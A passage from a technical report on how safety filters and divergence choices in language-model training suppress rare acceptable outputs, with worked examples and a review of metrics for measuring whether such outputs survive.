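Dymetman shows with five outputs that reverse KL can favor the wrong model even when $q$ is almost identical to $p^*$. Three of the outputs are acceptable, with cost 0, and two are unacceptable, with cost 1. He compares several candidate models, including these two:

| Distribution | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | $y_4$ | $y_5$ | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
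| Base model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Ideal filter $p^*$ | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Faithful candidate | 0.186 | 0.409 | 0.335 | 0.028 | 0.042 | 93% |
| Concentrated candidate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 98% |

The faithful candidate keeps 93% of the ideal probability of every acceptable output. The concentrated candidate keeps 25% for $y_1$ and 11% for $y_2$. Their total variation distances from $p^*$ are 0.07 and 0.54, respectively.

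To see which one training prefers, recall that $D_{\text{KL}}(m\,\|\,q)$ equals the KL divergence from the base model, plus $\lambda$ times the average cost, plus a constant. The divergence from the base model is 0.441 nats for the faithful candidate and 1.223 for the concentrated one. Leaving out the constant, the two scores are therefore

$$0.441 + 0.07\lambda \quad\text{and}\quad 1.223 + 0.02\lambda,$$

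and lower is better. The faithful candidate wins up to $\lambda \approx 15.6$, and the concentrated one wins above that. At the crossing point, $q$ is within two ten-millionths of $p^*$ in total variation. The target is nearly perfect, yet the objective now prefers the candidate that is much further from it, because every percentage point of unacceptable output adds $0.01\lambda$ to the score, while the loss of variety adds a fixed amount.

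Above $\lambda \approx 54$, a model that always answers $y_1$ beats both candidates. Dymetman notes that $p^*$ would still beat all of them, so the problem occurs only when the model being trained can't match $p^*$. Forward KL ranks the two candidates in the opposite order, with 0.07 nats for the faithful one and 0.91 for the concentrated one.

He then trains a tiny model whose probabilities he can calculate exactly. It generates sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is acceptable if its first and last tokens match. The model's prediction of the last token depends only on the middle one. At $\lambda = 5$, 97% of its output consists of the three sequences that repeat a single token. At $\lambda = 10$, one sequence accounts for 97%. The other six acceptable sequences have about 49% of the probability under $p^*$, but the trained model almost never generates them.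 Its total variation distance from $p^*$ levels off near 0.67, although a model of the same type can reach about 0.37.

Minimizing forward KL doesn't help much either. The resulting model produces acceptable sequences only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base model, which is still too low for a safety filter. A model this limited fails at least one requirement whichever divergence it minimizes, and the choice of divergence determines which one.

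Giving the model more capacity doesn't fully solve the problem. When Dymetman let the last token depend on both earlier ones, the model could represent $p^*$ exactly, but training with a strong filter still collapsed. The early push toward acceptable outputs drove the model to a single sequence before it could approach $p^*$. Starting from a model already trained with a moderate filter substantially reduced the collapse. He presents collapse under a strong filter as a qualitative prediction, since the argument relies on how easy it is for language models to memorize one text and how hard it is for them to match $p^*$.

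### Between forward and reverse KL

A developer doesn't have to choose one extreme or the other. Kruszewski and colleagues train with the α-divergences, a family of measures that runs from forward KL to reverse KL:

$$D_\alpha(m, p^*) = \frac{1 - \sum_y m(y)^{\alpha}\,p^*(y)^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

The $\alpha$-divergence approaches forward KL as $\alpha$ goes to 0 and reverse KL as $\alpha$ goes to 1. Between those limits it stays finite even if the model produces outputs that have zero probability under $p^*$, so training can use $p^*$ directly as the target.

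Their method, α-DPG, samples answers from the current model and gives each one a pseudo-reward, so called because it depends on the model's own probabilities as well as on the answer:

$$\hat R(y) = \min\left(\left(\frac{p^*(y)}{m(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1,\; 10\right).$$

A wrong answer gets a reward of −1, because $p^*(y) = 0$. A correct answer gets 0 if the model already gives it its ideal probability, and more if the model gives it too little. If a correct answer has fallen to 1% of its ideal probability, its reward is about 0.005 at $\alpha = 0.999$, 9 at $\alpha = 0.5$, and 10 at $\alpha = 0$, where the cap lowers it from 99. Near $\alpha = 1$, all correct answers get almost the same reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards. At low $\alpha$, the correct answers to which the model gives too little probability get the largest rewards.

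This helps a rare answer only if the answer is sampled. The cap also makes the method less able to restore answers whose probability has fallen very far, but without it training is unstable at low $\alpha$. The method computes $p^*(y)$ using the base model's success rate on each problem, which it estimates from four samples during training. Estimating the rate from 128 samples before training brought no clear benefit.

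An example with three outputs shows how $\alpha$ trades even coverage of acceptable outputs against the rate of unacceptable ones. The ideal filter splits its probability evenly between two acceptable outputs. One candidate gives each of them 33% and an unacceptable output 34%. The other gives the acceptable outputs 80% and 10% and the unacceptable one 10%. The first candidate has the lower forward KL, 0.42 versus 0.57, even though about a third of its outputs are unacceptable. By $\alpha = 0.5$, the second candidate has the lower divergence, 0.58 versus 0.75.

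### The theorem-proving experiment

Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on proofs in Lean, where the proof checker serves as an exact filter. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, and used 10,000 problems known to be solvable, 200 of them held out for testing. They mainly compared the method with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same problem. They ran GRPO both without a KL penalty and with a strong one. Each model made 256 attempts at every test problem.

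| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 | Variety of lemmas (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| α-DPG, $\alpha = 0.25$ | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, $\alpha = 0.999$ | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

GRPO without a penalty does much better than the base model with few attempts per problem, but the base model does better by about 16 attempts. On one test problem, all 16 of GRPO's attempts produced the same proof. The model trained with $\alpha = 0.25$ outperforms the base model with both few and many attempts, and it has the highest pass@256 of any method in the study, including two that change the reward to preserve diversity.

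The base model solved 173 of the 200 test problems at least once in 256 attempts, and the model trained with GRPO without a penalty solved 162, so at least 11 problems became unsolvable by this measure. The model trained with $\alpha = 0.999$ behaved similarly. With $\alpha = 0.25$, only three problems became unsolvable. Some of these changes may be luck, because a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts 60% of the time.

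The contrast between high and low $\alpha$ is convincing, but α-DPG's advantage over a plain KL penalty is small. GRPO with a strong KL penalty solved 174 problems, and α-DPG with $\alpha = 0.25$ solved 177. Results also vary a good deal between neighboring settings, with pass@256 at 86.0% for $\alpha = 0.96$, 81.5% for 0.97 and 83.5% for 0.98. A developer who already uses a substantial KL penalty may have most of the benefit.

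The run with the strong penalty also shows how far training can stop short of its target. Its penalty of 0.1 corresponds to $\lambda = 10$. By the formula for $q$, the trained model should then fail only about once in 22,000 attempts on a problem that the base model solves half the time. Its average failure rate was 39%. The model was far from the optimum of the penalized objective, so its good coverage is little evidence of what coverage would be at that optimum.

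Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the divergence rather than the target. They leave open whether the divergence matters because it changes the best available model or the path training takes, and they suggest raising $\alpha$ gradually to find out. Results from Dymetman's small models suggest both can happen. The evidence for α-DPG comes from one base model and one task.

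Pass@256 also doesn't fully measure tail coverage for a safety filter, because a model gets full credit for a problem if it finds one proof, however many others it has lost. The entropy of the lemmas is closer to what matters for R, and it is slightly lower for $\alpha = 0.25$ than for the base model. But the entropy also counts failed attempts, so part of the drop could come from removing bad proofs.

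### Training against outputs that score badly

Safety researchers often worry about the opposite problem, that training leaves too many rare unsafe outputs. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when it samples one, which happens less often as the model improves. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans et al., 2025) addresses this with RePULSe, a method that trains a second model to find the bad outputs.

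The second model aims at a distribution that reweights the current model toward high costs:

$$\sigma(y) \propto m(y)\,e^{\gamma c(y)},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how strongly it concentrates on them. Each training step then lowers

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim m}[c(y)] + w\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\sigma}[\log m(y)],$$

treating $\sigma$ as fixed during the step. The first term is the usual average cost, and the second, with weight $w$, directly reduces the probability of outputs drawn from $\sigma$. Because the second model never matches $\sigma$ exactly, the method reweights its samples to correct for the difference.

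Zhao and colleagues train the second model with a forward KL, so that it covers as many kinds of bad output as possible. They contrast this with training a model to produce good outputs, where "finding one or several modes may be acceptable". But coverage matters for good outputs too if the aim is to preserve R.

The smallest experiment with RePULSe used DistilGPT2, a small language model, with a toxicity classifier, a single prompt and two-token outputs, so that the total probability of a list of offensive words could be calculated exactly. Standard reinforcement learning cut this probability quickly and then made little further progress. RePULSe continued to reduce it and reached a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

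Zhao and colleagues also trained chat models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, with outputs of up to 20 and 100 tokens. Both learned from 20,000 prompts, some adversarial. An output counted as bad if its reward was below −5 for the smaller model (rewards ran from about −7 to 7) or below −7 for the larger one (usually about −10 to 10). All methods had the same sample budget, so RePULSe made only half as many updates to the main model. It still gave a better trade-off between average return (reward minus a KL penalty) and bad outputs, although for the smaller model only where bad outputs were already rare. It also seemed to resist an automated attack better in a test with ten prompts. With weaker KL penalties, however, baselines trained for twice as many passes over the data did much better, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to training being far from finished.

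The main results include no separate measure of diversity. The KL penalty in the average return doesn't substitute for one. Zhao and colleagues show that the return is the negative of the reverse KL from the optimal model, rescaled and shifted by a constant, and reverse KL increases only slightly when a model drops rare outputs.

In the cleaning-products example, RePULSe could suppress R, the acceptable answer. With $\gamma = 1$ and the base model as $m$, the harmful instructions, U, make up 83% of the draws from $\sigma$ and R about 1%. Suppose training then cuts the probability of U to 0.0005 while R is still at 0.01. Now $\sigma$ produces R 6.4% of the time and U 2.3%, so training pushes down R nearly three times as often as U. Perspective's toxicity scores became misleading in the same way after strong filtering. A target limited to outputs above a cost threshold would exclude R if the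 threshold lay between the costs of R and U, but in limited tests, Zhao and colleagues found that a threshold worked less well than exponential weights.

### Rejecting what training lets through

Training can also do most of the work and leave the rest to rejection sampling. Kim and colleagues propose this in a method called GUARD. They train a model $m$ toward $p^*$ with forward KL, then draw from it until an output passes the filter. If $m'$ is the distribution of the outputs that pass and $a$ is the share of draws that pass, then

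$$D_{\text{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,m) = D_{\text{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,m') + \log\frac{1}{a}.$$

Both terms on the right are nonnegative, so reducing the trained model's forward KL limits both the distortion that remains after rejection and the number of attempts.

Training raised the pass rate on both requirements tested, which the base models rarely met. The first was that a 30-token text from Gemma-2B, a small open model, contain the word "amazing". Its pass rate rose from 0.23% to 41.6%, or about 180-fold. The second was that a story with a gloomy opening end on a very positive sentence, according to a sentiment classifier. Its pass rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%.

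Prompting the model for text that passes the filter raises the pass rate with less compute than training, but it made the samples much less varied. Kim and colleagues measured how much the texts in a sample overlapped in sequences of five tokens. For the word "amazing", the overlap was 0.032 under $p^*$, 0.040 with training and rejection, and 0.156 with prompting and rejection. Prompted texts also tended to use the word near the beginning. Prompting was still a useful starting point for training because it produced enough passing texts to learn from.

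These results are encouraging for the general variety of outputs, but an average overlap would barely change if a class as rare as R were lost. Rejection can't restore an answer that training has suppressed. In the medicine example, adding rejection to the forward KL fit removes every wrong dose, but B's correct dose rises only from 1% to 1.2%, far below its ideal 10%. After the reverse KL fit, it stays at about one in a million. Some samplers correct for this, but one of them, independent Metropolis–Hastings, approached $p^*$ too slowly to be practical when Kim and colleagues tested it.

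The gain in speed would also be smaller for many safety filters, because most of the base model's answers already pass. Training first makes more sense for prompts that the base model mostly answers unsafely.

### From a proof checker to a safety cost

Mode-dropping works the same way in any domain, so a safety filter trained with reverse KL can lose acceptable answers just as a theorem prover loses proofs. These are in addition to any acceptable answers that the cost function itself removes. A better divergence preserves more answers during training, but it doesn't correct errors in the cost function, a problem that Lean's exact checker doesn't have.

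Leaked errors also matter more. With $\alpha = 0.25$, 38% of single attempts at a proof fail, which is harmless because Lean rejects them, but a chat model's answer usually goes straight to the user. Kruszewski and colleagues warn that their techniques keep more diversity but adhere less closely to the checker, which could be more concerning when developers use them to align models with policies. They suggest that methods like GUARD may help but point out that these need a checker while the model is in use. For safety, that checker would normally be another learned score. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method can still produce undesirable outputs if the filter misjudges them. Conversely, if the threshold wrongly excludes R, the model never gives R, whereas training alone would have left a small chance of it.

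Rewarding neglected answers carries a further risk when the score can be wrong. In Lean, every answer that α-DPG restores is a correct proof. With a safety cost, it would restore any answer scored as acceptable, including unsafe ones that the cost misses. Collapsing onto the usual warning removes these unsafe answers along with R, but a model that covers its target well keeps them, so a developer who improves coverage needs a cost that misses fewer unsafe outputs.

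## Which measurements show whether rare acceptable outputs survive?

The usual summary statistics are poor measures of coverage for rare acceptable outputs. Suppose a filter starts to block every output in a class that makes up 0.1% of acceptable outputs. The overall false-positive rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points, say from 2.0% to 2.1%. On a test set of 10,000 acceptable outputs, the standard error of a 2% rate is about 0.14 percentage points, so a developer could easily mistake the loss of the whole class for sampling noise.

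Average quality is no better a measure of whether rare acceptable answers survive. If raters give the blocked answers 9 out of 10 and everything else 7, losing the blocked answers lowers the average by 0.002. If raters dislike the unusual style and give those answers 5, losing them raises the average.

KL divergence has the same weakness, as the toxicologist's account showed. If the class becomes a thousand times rarer, the forward KL is only about 0.006 nats, compared with 0.025 nats from $p^*$ to $q$ in the cleaning-products example at $\lambda = 1$.

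All these statistics are averages that weight each output by its probability, so a class that makes up a thousandth of the outputs has about a thousandth of the influence. A larger sample makes the average more precise but doesn't give the class any more weight.

### Retention by class

The most direct remedy is to calculate the retention ratio separately for each class. For a class $C$ under exact reweighting, it is

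$$\frac{q(C)}{p^*(C)} = \bar w_C\,\frac{P_{\text{acc}}}{Z},$$

where $\bar w_C$ is the average weight $e^{-\lambda c(y)}$ of base-model outputs in the class. In the example at $\lambda = 1$, the ratios are 1.05 for the usual warning A, 0.64 for the fuller warning B and 0.14 for the toxicologist's account R.

A developer can apply the formula without sampling from the filtered system, by scoring base-model outputs from the class and averaging their weights. A general sample from the base model gives $Z$ (the average weight) and, once people have labeled it, $P_{\text{acc}}$. This method works only for exact reweighting. For best-of-n or a trained model, the developer needs the class's actual probability under that system, which for very rare classes is too small to estimate by counting draws.

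The ratio is an average over the class. Suppose the toxicologist's account has ten equally likely phrasings, and the learned cost is 0 for one of them and 4 for the other nine. At $\lambda = 1$, the class keeps 12% of its ideal probability, but 86% of the accounts users still see have the zero-cost phrasing. If the differences between phrasings matter, the classes need to be narrower.

### What pass@k counts

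The retention ratio doesn't say whether anyone will actually see the output, because that also depends on the number of draws. The standard measure with a stated number of draws is pass@k, and its usual estimator comes from research on programming. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew $n$ programs for each problem, counted the $c$ programs that passed all the tests, and calculated

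$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ programs that contain no correct one. They used $n = 200$ and $k$ up to 100. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100.

Estimating the success rate as $c/n$ and substituting it into $1-(1-c/n)^k$ underestimates pass@k on average. With one success in 200 draws, this method gives 39% for pass@100, whereas the unbiased estimator gives 50%.

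For a safety filter, pass@k depends heavily on what counts as a success. If any acceptable output counts, pass@1 in the example is 99.8% at $\lambda = 1$, and it rises as the filter gets stronger, even though R disappears. If only R counts, pass@100 is 67% under the ideal filter, 14% at $\lambda = 1$ and 2% at $\lambda = 2$. A developer therefore needs to measure pass@k separately for each class.

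The estimator is unbiased but can be imprecise. At $\lambda = 1$, the true pass@100 is 14%, but a run of 200 draws has a 73% chance of containing no R, which makes the estimate zero for every $k$. If R appears once, the estimate for pass@100 is 50%.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the formula requires independent draws for the same prompt. The final outputs of sequential Monte Carlo don't meet this requirement, because many of them may descend from the same partial output. A draw should also mean one answer delivered to a user. Best-of-4 takes four samples from the base model for each delivered answer, and counting all four would credit the system with answers it discarded.

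Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognize the right answer among the samples. A fine-tuned version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems when one of 100 programs was chosen using the unit tests, but only 44.5% when the program with the highest average log-probability was chosen. Users of a chat assistant have no unit tests to help them choose.

As in the theorem-proving experiment, the choice of $k$ can change which model looks better. In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model while skipping the training examples on which it had already improved most. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this lowered pass@1 from 53.0% to 51.4% on one set of Python problems but raised pass@16 from 74.7% to 78.8%. This experiment also measured correctness rather than safety.

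### The coverage profile

The coverage profile shows how much of a target distribution a model has made much rarer. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, introduced it to study how well pretraining prepares a model for later training or repeated sampling. With $p^*$ as the target and $q$ as the model, it is

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y\sim p^*}\left[\frac{p^*(y)}{q(y)} \geq N\right],$$

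the share of the ideal distribution whose probability has fallen by a factor of $N$ or more. Lower is better. The forward KL is the average of $\log(p^*(y)/q(y))$ over the same outputs, and the coverage profile gives the upper tail of that quantity.

An average can improve while its tail gets worse. Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task and found that KL fell steadily during training while coverage sometimes deteriorated. With many attempts per problem, coverage also predicted pass@N better than KL did. They prove that for $N \geq e$,

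$$\text{Cov}_N \leq \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,q)}{\log(N/e)},$$

but this is too weak to protect a rare class. At $\lambda = 2$ the forward KL in the example is 0.070 nats, so at most 1.2% of the ideal distribution can have become a thousand times rarer. R makes up only 1.1% of it, so the bound alone would allow R to become a thousand times rarer.

In general, nobody can calculate the coverage profile, because the target's probabilities are unknown. A reweighting filter is an exception. Substituting the definitions of $p^*$ and $q$ turns the condition into a cutoff on the cost:

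$$c(y) \geq \frac{\log N + \log(P_{\text{acc}}/Z)}{\lambda}.$$

The developer only has to find the share of acceptable base-model outputs whose cost is above the cutoff. For $N = 2$, the cutoff is about 0.75 at $\lambda = 1$, and only R's cost is above it. At $\lambda = 2$, the cutoff is about 0.39, and B's cost is above it too.

| | $N=2$ | $N=5$ | $N=10$ | $N=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 1$ | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0 | 0 |
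| $\lambda = 2$ | 0.12 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0 |

B causes all of the increase from 0.011 to 0.12 at $N = 2$ by falling to 40% of its ideal probability, so the increase is not evidence that rare answers are being lost. R goes from 7 times rarer to 50 times rarer but contributes 0.011 both times. More generally, a class that makes up 0.1% of the ideal distribution can never add more than 0.001 to the profile, however large its loss. The definition also averages over prompts, so it can hide a small group of badly affected prompts.

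Calculating the profile within each class solves this. For R alone, the profile is 1 at $N = 5$ and 0 at $N = 10$ when $\lambda = 1$. When $\lambda = 2$, it is still 1 at $N = 50$. Within a class of real texts with different costs, the profile would also show when one phrasing survives and the other nine almost disappear.

For a trained model $m$, the developer can calculate $p(y)/(P_{\text{acc}}\,m(y))$ for acceptable base-model outputs, since both models assign a probability to any text. But a long text can become much rarer because the trained model prefers different wording. If training lowers the probability of each token by 5%, a 100-token text becomes about 170 times rarer, even if other texts that make the same point gain all the probability it loses. The text-level profile would then show a severe loss although the class's total probability had not changed. That total is therefore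 a better basis for a trained model's profile.

### Precision, recall and nearest neighbors

Researchers who evaluate image generators have a similar problem, since a model can produce realistic pictures of only a few subjects. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, split the difference between two distributions into precision, roughly how much of the model's output belongs to the target, and recall, how much of the target the model covers. For each $t > 0$, their curve contains a point with

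$$\text{recall} = \sum_y \min\left(p^*(y),\, \frac{q(y)}{t}\right), \qquad \text{precision} = t \times \text{recall}.$$

At $t = 1$, precision and recall both equal 1 minus the total variation distance. In the example, both are 0.951 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.923 at $\lambda = 2$. As $t$ approaches zero, recall approaches the share of the target that the model can produce at all. Sykes, Simon and Rabin (2024) observe in *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models* that later versions of these metrics concentrate on such extreme values. For an exponential filter, the extreme value of recall is always 1 because the weights never remove an output completely.

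At any point on the precision-recall curve, losing a class lowers recall by at most the class's share of the target. Sajjadi and colleagues sorted the samples into 20 clusters before comparing them. A class with a 0.1% share would probably end up in a cluster with something more common, and the comparison would then miss its loss.

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed a measure that they call coverage, which is unrelated to the coverage profile. It starts by embedding every output, which means representing it as a point in space so that similar outputs are close together. Around each reference output, it draws a ball that reaches to the $k$-th nearest other reference output. Coverage is the share of these balls that contain at least one generated output. (A companion measure, density, is about realism.)

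One of their experiments resembles what a reweighting filter does. They took a target with ten clusters and gradually moved the generated samples from nine of them into the tenth. Coverage fell gradually from the start, while an older form of recall from Kynkäänniemi and colleagues didn't fall until about 90% of the samples were in one cluster.

Even so, coverage is an average over reference outputs. With $k = 5$ and large samples of equal size, Naeem and colleagues show that its expected value is about 0.969 when the two distributions are identical. By the same argument, a well-separated class with retention ratio $\rho$ has an expected coverage of about

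$$1 - \frac{1}{(1+\rho)^5}.$$

Suppose the answers in the cleaning-products example form separate clusters. At $\lambda = 1$, the coverage of R falls from 0.97 to 0.49, but overall coverage falls only from 0.969 to 0.961. At $\lambda = 2$, the coverage of R is 0.09 and overall coverage is 0.947. The measure is therefore useful when computed within a class, although it falls less than the retention ratio. At $\lambda = 1$, R loses 86% of its probability but only about half its coverage, because one generated output is enough to cover a ball. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) also points out that this kind of coverage misses mismatches in density.

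The balls are also too large for very rare classes. If a class has five or fewer members in the reference sample, each member has at most four neighbors from its own class, so a ball that reaches the fifth neighbor extends into another class. Outputs from that class can then fill the ball. In a sample of 10,000, this affects any class with a share of 0.05% or less.

*Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested six pairs of realism and diversity measures on simple artificial data where the right answer was clear. In a check similar to the one with ten clusters, three of the six diversity measures responded correctly when nine clusters shrank together. Every measure failed many other checks. The size of the reference dataset affected all of them, in many cases even at around 10,000 items. The paper concludes that none of them can establish whether a model is good in absolute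 terms. Since the cluster check removes nine clusters out of ten, passing it is only weak evidence that a measure would detect the loss of something as rare as R.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

Good–Turing estimation seems well suited to rare outputs. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) traces the method to codebreaking in World War II. It estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of all classes that don't appear in a sample, by dividing the number of classes that appear exactly once by the number of draws. If three classes appear exactly once in 100 draws, the next draw has roughly a 3% chance of belonging to a class not yet seen.

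However, the missing-mass estimate for a filtered system can improve when coverage gets worse. The expected missing mass after 100 draws is 0.36% for the ideal filter and 0.07% for $q$ at $\lambda = 2$. The sample from the stronger filter is more complete because rare outputs make up less of what that filter produces. A system that always gives the usual warning has a missing mass of zero after one draw.

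Sampling is more useful for finding classes that a test set lacks. A developer can draw outputs from the base model, have people group the acceptable ones into classes, and estimate how often the next acceptable output would belong to a new class. The estimate depends heavily on the grouping, since almost every long text would otherwise count as its own class. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) groups outputs by overlapping words in one analysis and treats the results as upper bounds, because paraphrases left in separate classes inflate the estimate.

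The estimate also isn't precise enough to rule out a missing class with a share of 0.1%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviews a guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the error after $n$ draws is at most

$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

With 10,000 draws, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a margin of about 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 26 million draws. This margin is a worst case, and in simulations with two simple distributions, *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found that the estimate stayed close to the truth. Relative accuracy is harder to achieve. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator of the missing mass has a relative error that shrinks to zero for every distribution as the number of draws grows.

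### Why diversity scores miss particular losses

Ecologists describe the diversity of a habitat by an effective number of species, and the same formulas apply to classes of output. If the classes have shares $s_i$, the Hill number of order $a$ is

$$D_a = \left(\sum_i s_i^{\,a}\right)^{1/(1-a)}.$$

The Hill number of order $a$ is 10 for every $a$ when ten classes are equally common. As $a$ approaches 1, it approaches the exponential of the Shannon entropy, $-\sum_i s_i\log s_i$, where $s_i$ is the share of outputs in class $i$. At $a = 2$, it is the reciprocal of Simpson's index, $\sum_i s_i^2$, which is the probability that two random draws belong to the same class. Lower orders give rare classes more influence.

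In the example, the Shannon version falls from 1.50 under the ideal filter to 1.32 at $\lambda = 1$, mostly because of the loss of B. A different filter could raise the score while eliminating R. The table compares the ideal filter with three such cases.

| What users see | Order 0.1 | Shannon | Simpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal filter: A 87.9%, B 11.0%, R 1.1% | 2.68 | 1.50 | 1.27 |
| R disappears: A 70%, B 30% | 1.98 | 1.84 | 1.72 |
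| R disappears, and a rhyming warning and a quiz each get half its share | 3.36 | 1.51 | 1.27 |
| The harmful instructions U take R's place | 2.68 | 1.50 | 1.27 |

A cost function that favors fuller warnings could produce the second row. The Shannon and Simpson scores both rise there because A and B are more evenly balanced. The low-order score correctly falls in the second row, but in the third it rises more than the other scores because two new rare classes outweigh the one that disappeared. In the last row, an unsafe answer replaces a rare acceptable one, and no score changes.

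Changing the order of the diversity measure cannot fix this. Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, list symmetry among the properties that any diversity measure should have. Symmetry means that listing the classes in a different sequence doesn't change the score, so the score depends on how many classes there are and how common they are, but not on which ones they are. That is reasonable for a general summary, but it rules out detecting the loss of a particular class.

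Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, remove the need to define classes. The developer draws $n$ outputs and chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical outputs and usually 0 for completely different ones. The similarities between all pairs form a matrix $K$. The eigenvalues $\mu_i$ of $K/n$ add up to 1, and the score is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i \mu_i\log\mu_i\right).$$

If outputs in the same class are identical and different classes have nothing in common, the eigenvalues are the class shares, and the score equals the Shannon version of the Hill number. With real text, the score also depends on the similarity function. A function based on subject matter would rate the toxicologist's account as very similar to the usual warning, so losing the account would change the score even less.

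The Vendi Score has no reference distribution, so Friedman and Dieng say users should combine it with a measure of quality. Pasarkar and Dieng later showed that the score misses rare classes. It gave about 3 for a collection of four kinds of colored shapes, one of them very rare. They recommend using the score with orders from 0.1 to 0.5 instead. But these orders are generally more sensitive to small variations within a class, so a filter could raise the score by varying the wording of the usual warning.

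Diversity scores can still detect a general narrowing. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, use a version that needs only one answer per prompt and subtracts the variety of the prompts from the variety of the prompts and answers together. For the OLMo language model, the effective number was 339 for the training text and 297 for text sampled from the model without restriction. The test used continuations of only two to four tokens, but Wu and Farnia found the same kind of gap in two other model families. The base model may therefore have already lost some of the variety in its training data. The retention ratio does not count this loss because it treats the base model's proportions as the ideal.

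### A test set for rare acceptable outputs

For a sound test, the developer should write down the safety standard and list the classes of output that might be at risk, such as blunt clinical answers or replies in a minority dialect, before anyone looks at the filter's scores. Classes that other filters have suppressed are obvious candidates. Samples from the base model can suggest more, and the missing mass gives a rough idea of how many are still absent from the list.

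The examples must be chosen without using the filter's own cost. If a developer keeps only acceptable outputs with a cost below 1, the test set contains A and B but not R, and the lowest retention ratio at $\lambda = 1$ appears to be 0.64 instead of 0.14. Searching for acceptable outputs with high costs exaggerates the loss. Choosing them with another classifier trained on the same labels is not much safer, because that classifier probably makes many of the same errors.

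People who know the field or the dialect should label the examples without seeing the scores. They should see the prompt as well as the answer, because context can affect their judgment, as in the earlier finding that annotators judged tweets differently when they knew the writer's probable dialect. Some outputs will remain disputed, and it seems best to report them separately.

Retention concerns the base model's outputs, so the average weight should be calculated from samples of those outputs, in their natural proportions. An expert's answer may be better written and receive quite a different weight. Expert answers are still worth including as a separate group, particularly for classes that the base model produces too rarely to sample.

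Each acceptable example needs a matched unsafe one with the same subject and vocabulary and about the same length. Otherwise, a developer could get a perfect result by switching the filter off. For the toxicologist's account, the match would be an equally technical text that would help a poisoner. Two cost differences summarize the filter's behavior. The first, between the rare acceptable output and the usual acceptable ones, should be close to zero. The second, between the matched unsafe output and the rare acceptable one, should be large. The odds rule converts both into changes in odds. If the cost model only penalizes toxicological vocabulary, the first difference is large and the second is near zero.

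An evaluation should report each class separately, with the number of examples and a confidence interval. If a hard filter blocks none of 30 independent examples, its true blocking rate for the class could still be almost 10% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 examples with none blocked. Ten paraphrases of one answer don't count as ten independent examples. With many classes, the worst result will look bad partly by chance, so a developer should confirm it on new examples before changing the filter.

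The test also has to run the complete system, because costs alone don't capture what happens in sampling or training. For classes common enough to count, this means giving the system the prompts and reporting pass@k for each class, where $k$ is the number of answers a user would plausibly request. Refusals count as draws because, to the user, they are answers that didn't contain R.

A developer could reuse parts of recent work on diversity, though none of it supplies labeled rare answers with unsafe matches. The checks by Räisä and colleagues suggest a way to test a measure before trusting it, which is to deliberately delete a rare class from a sample of acceptable outputs and see whether the score changes. Malladi and colleagues use a task in which a model has to find one of exactly eight valid routes through a network. A developer could make one of those routes rare and give it a high cost,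 then compare each measurement with a loss whose exact size is known. This task can't establish how a real cost model treats a toxicologist's account, but it can expose a measurement that would fail to detect the account's loss.

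## How can very small output probabilities be estimated?

For a single known text, the calculation is easy. Suppose a clinician has written a 100-token version of the toxicologist's account, R. One pass through the base model gives the log-probability of each token, and adding these up gives the log-probability of the whole text:

$$\log p(y) = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Working with logarithms keeps the product from becoming too small for a computer to represent. The weight and $Z$ then convert the result into a probability under the filter:

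$$\log q(y) = \log p(y) - \lambda c(y) - \log Z.$$

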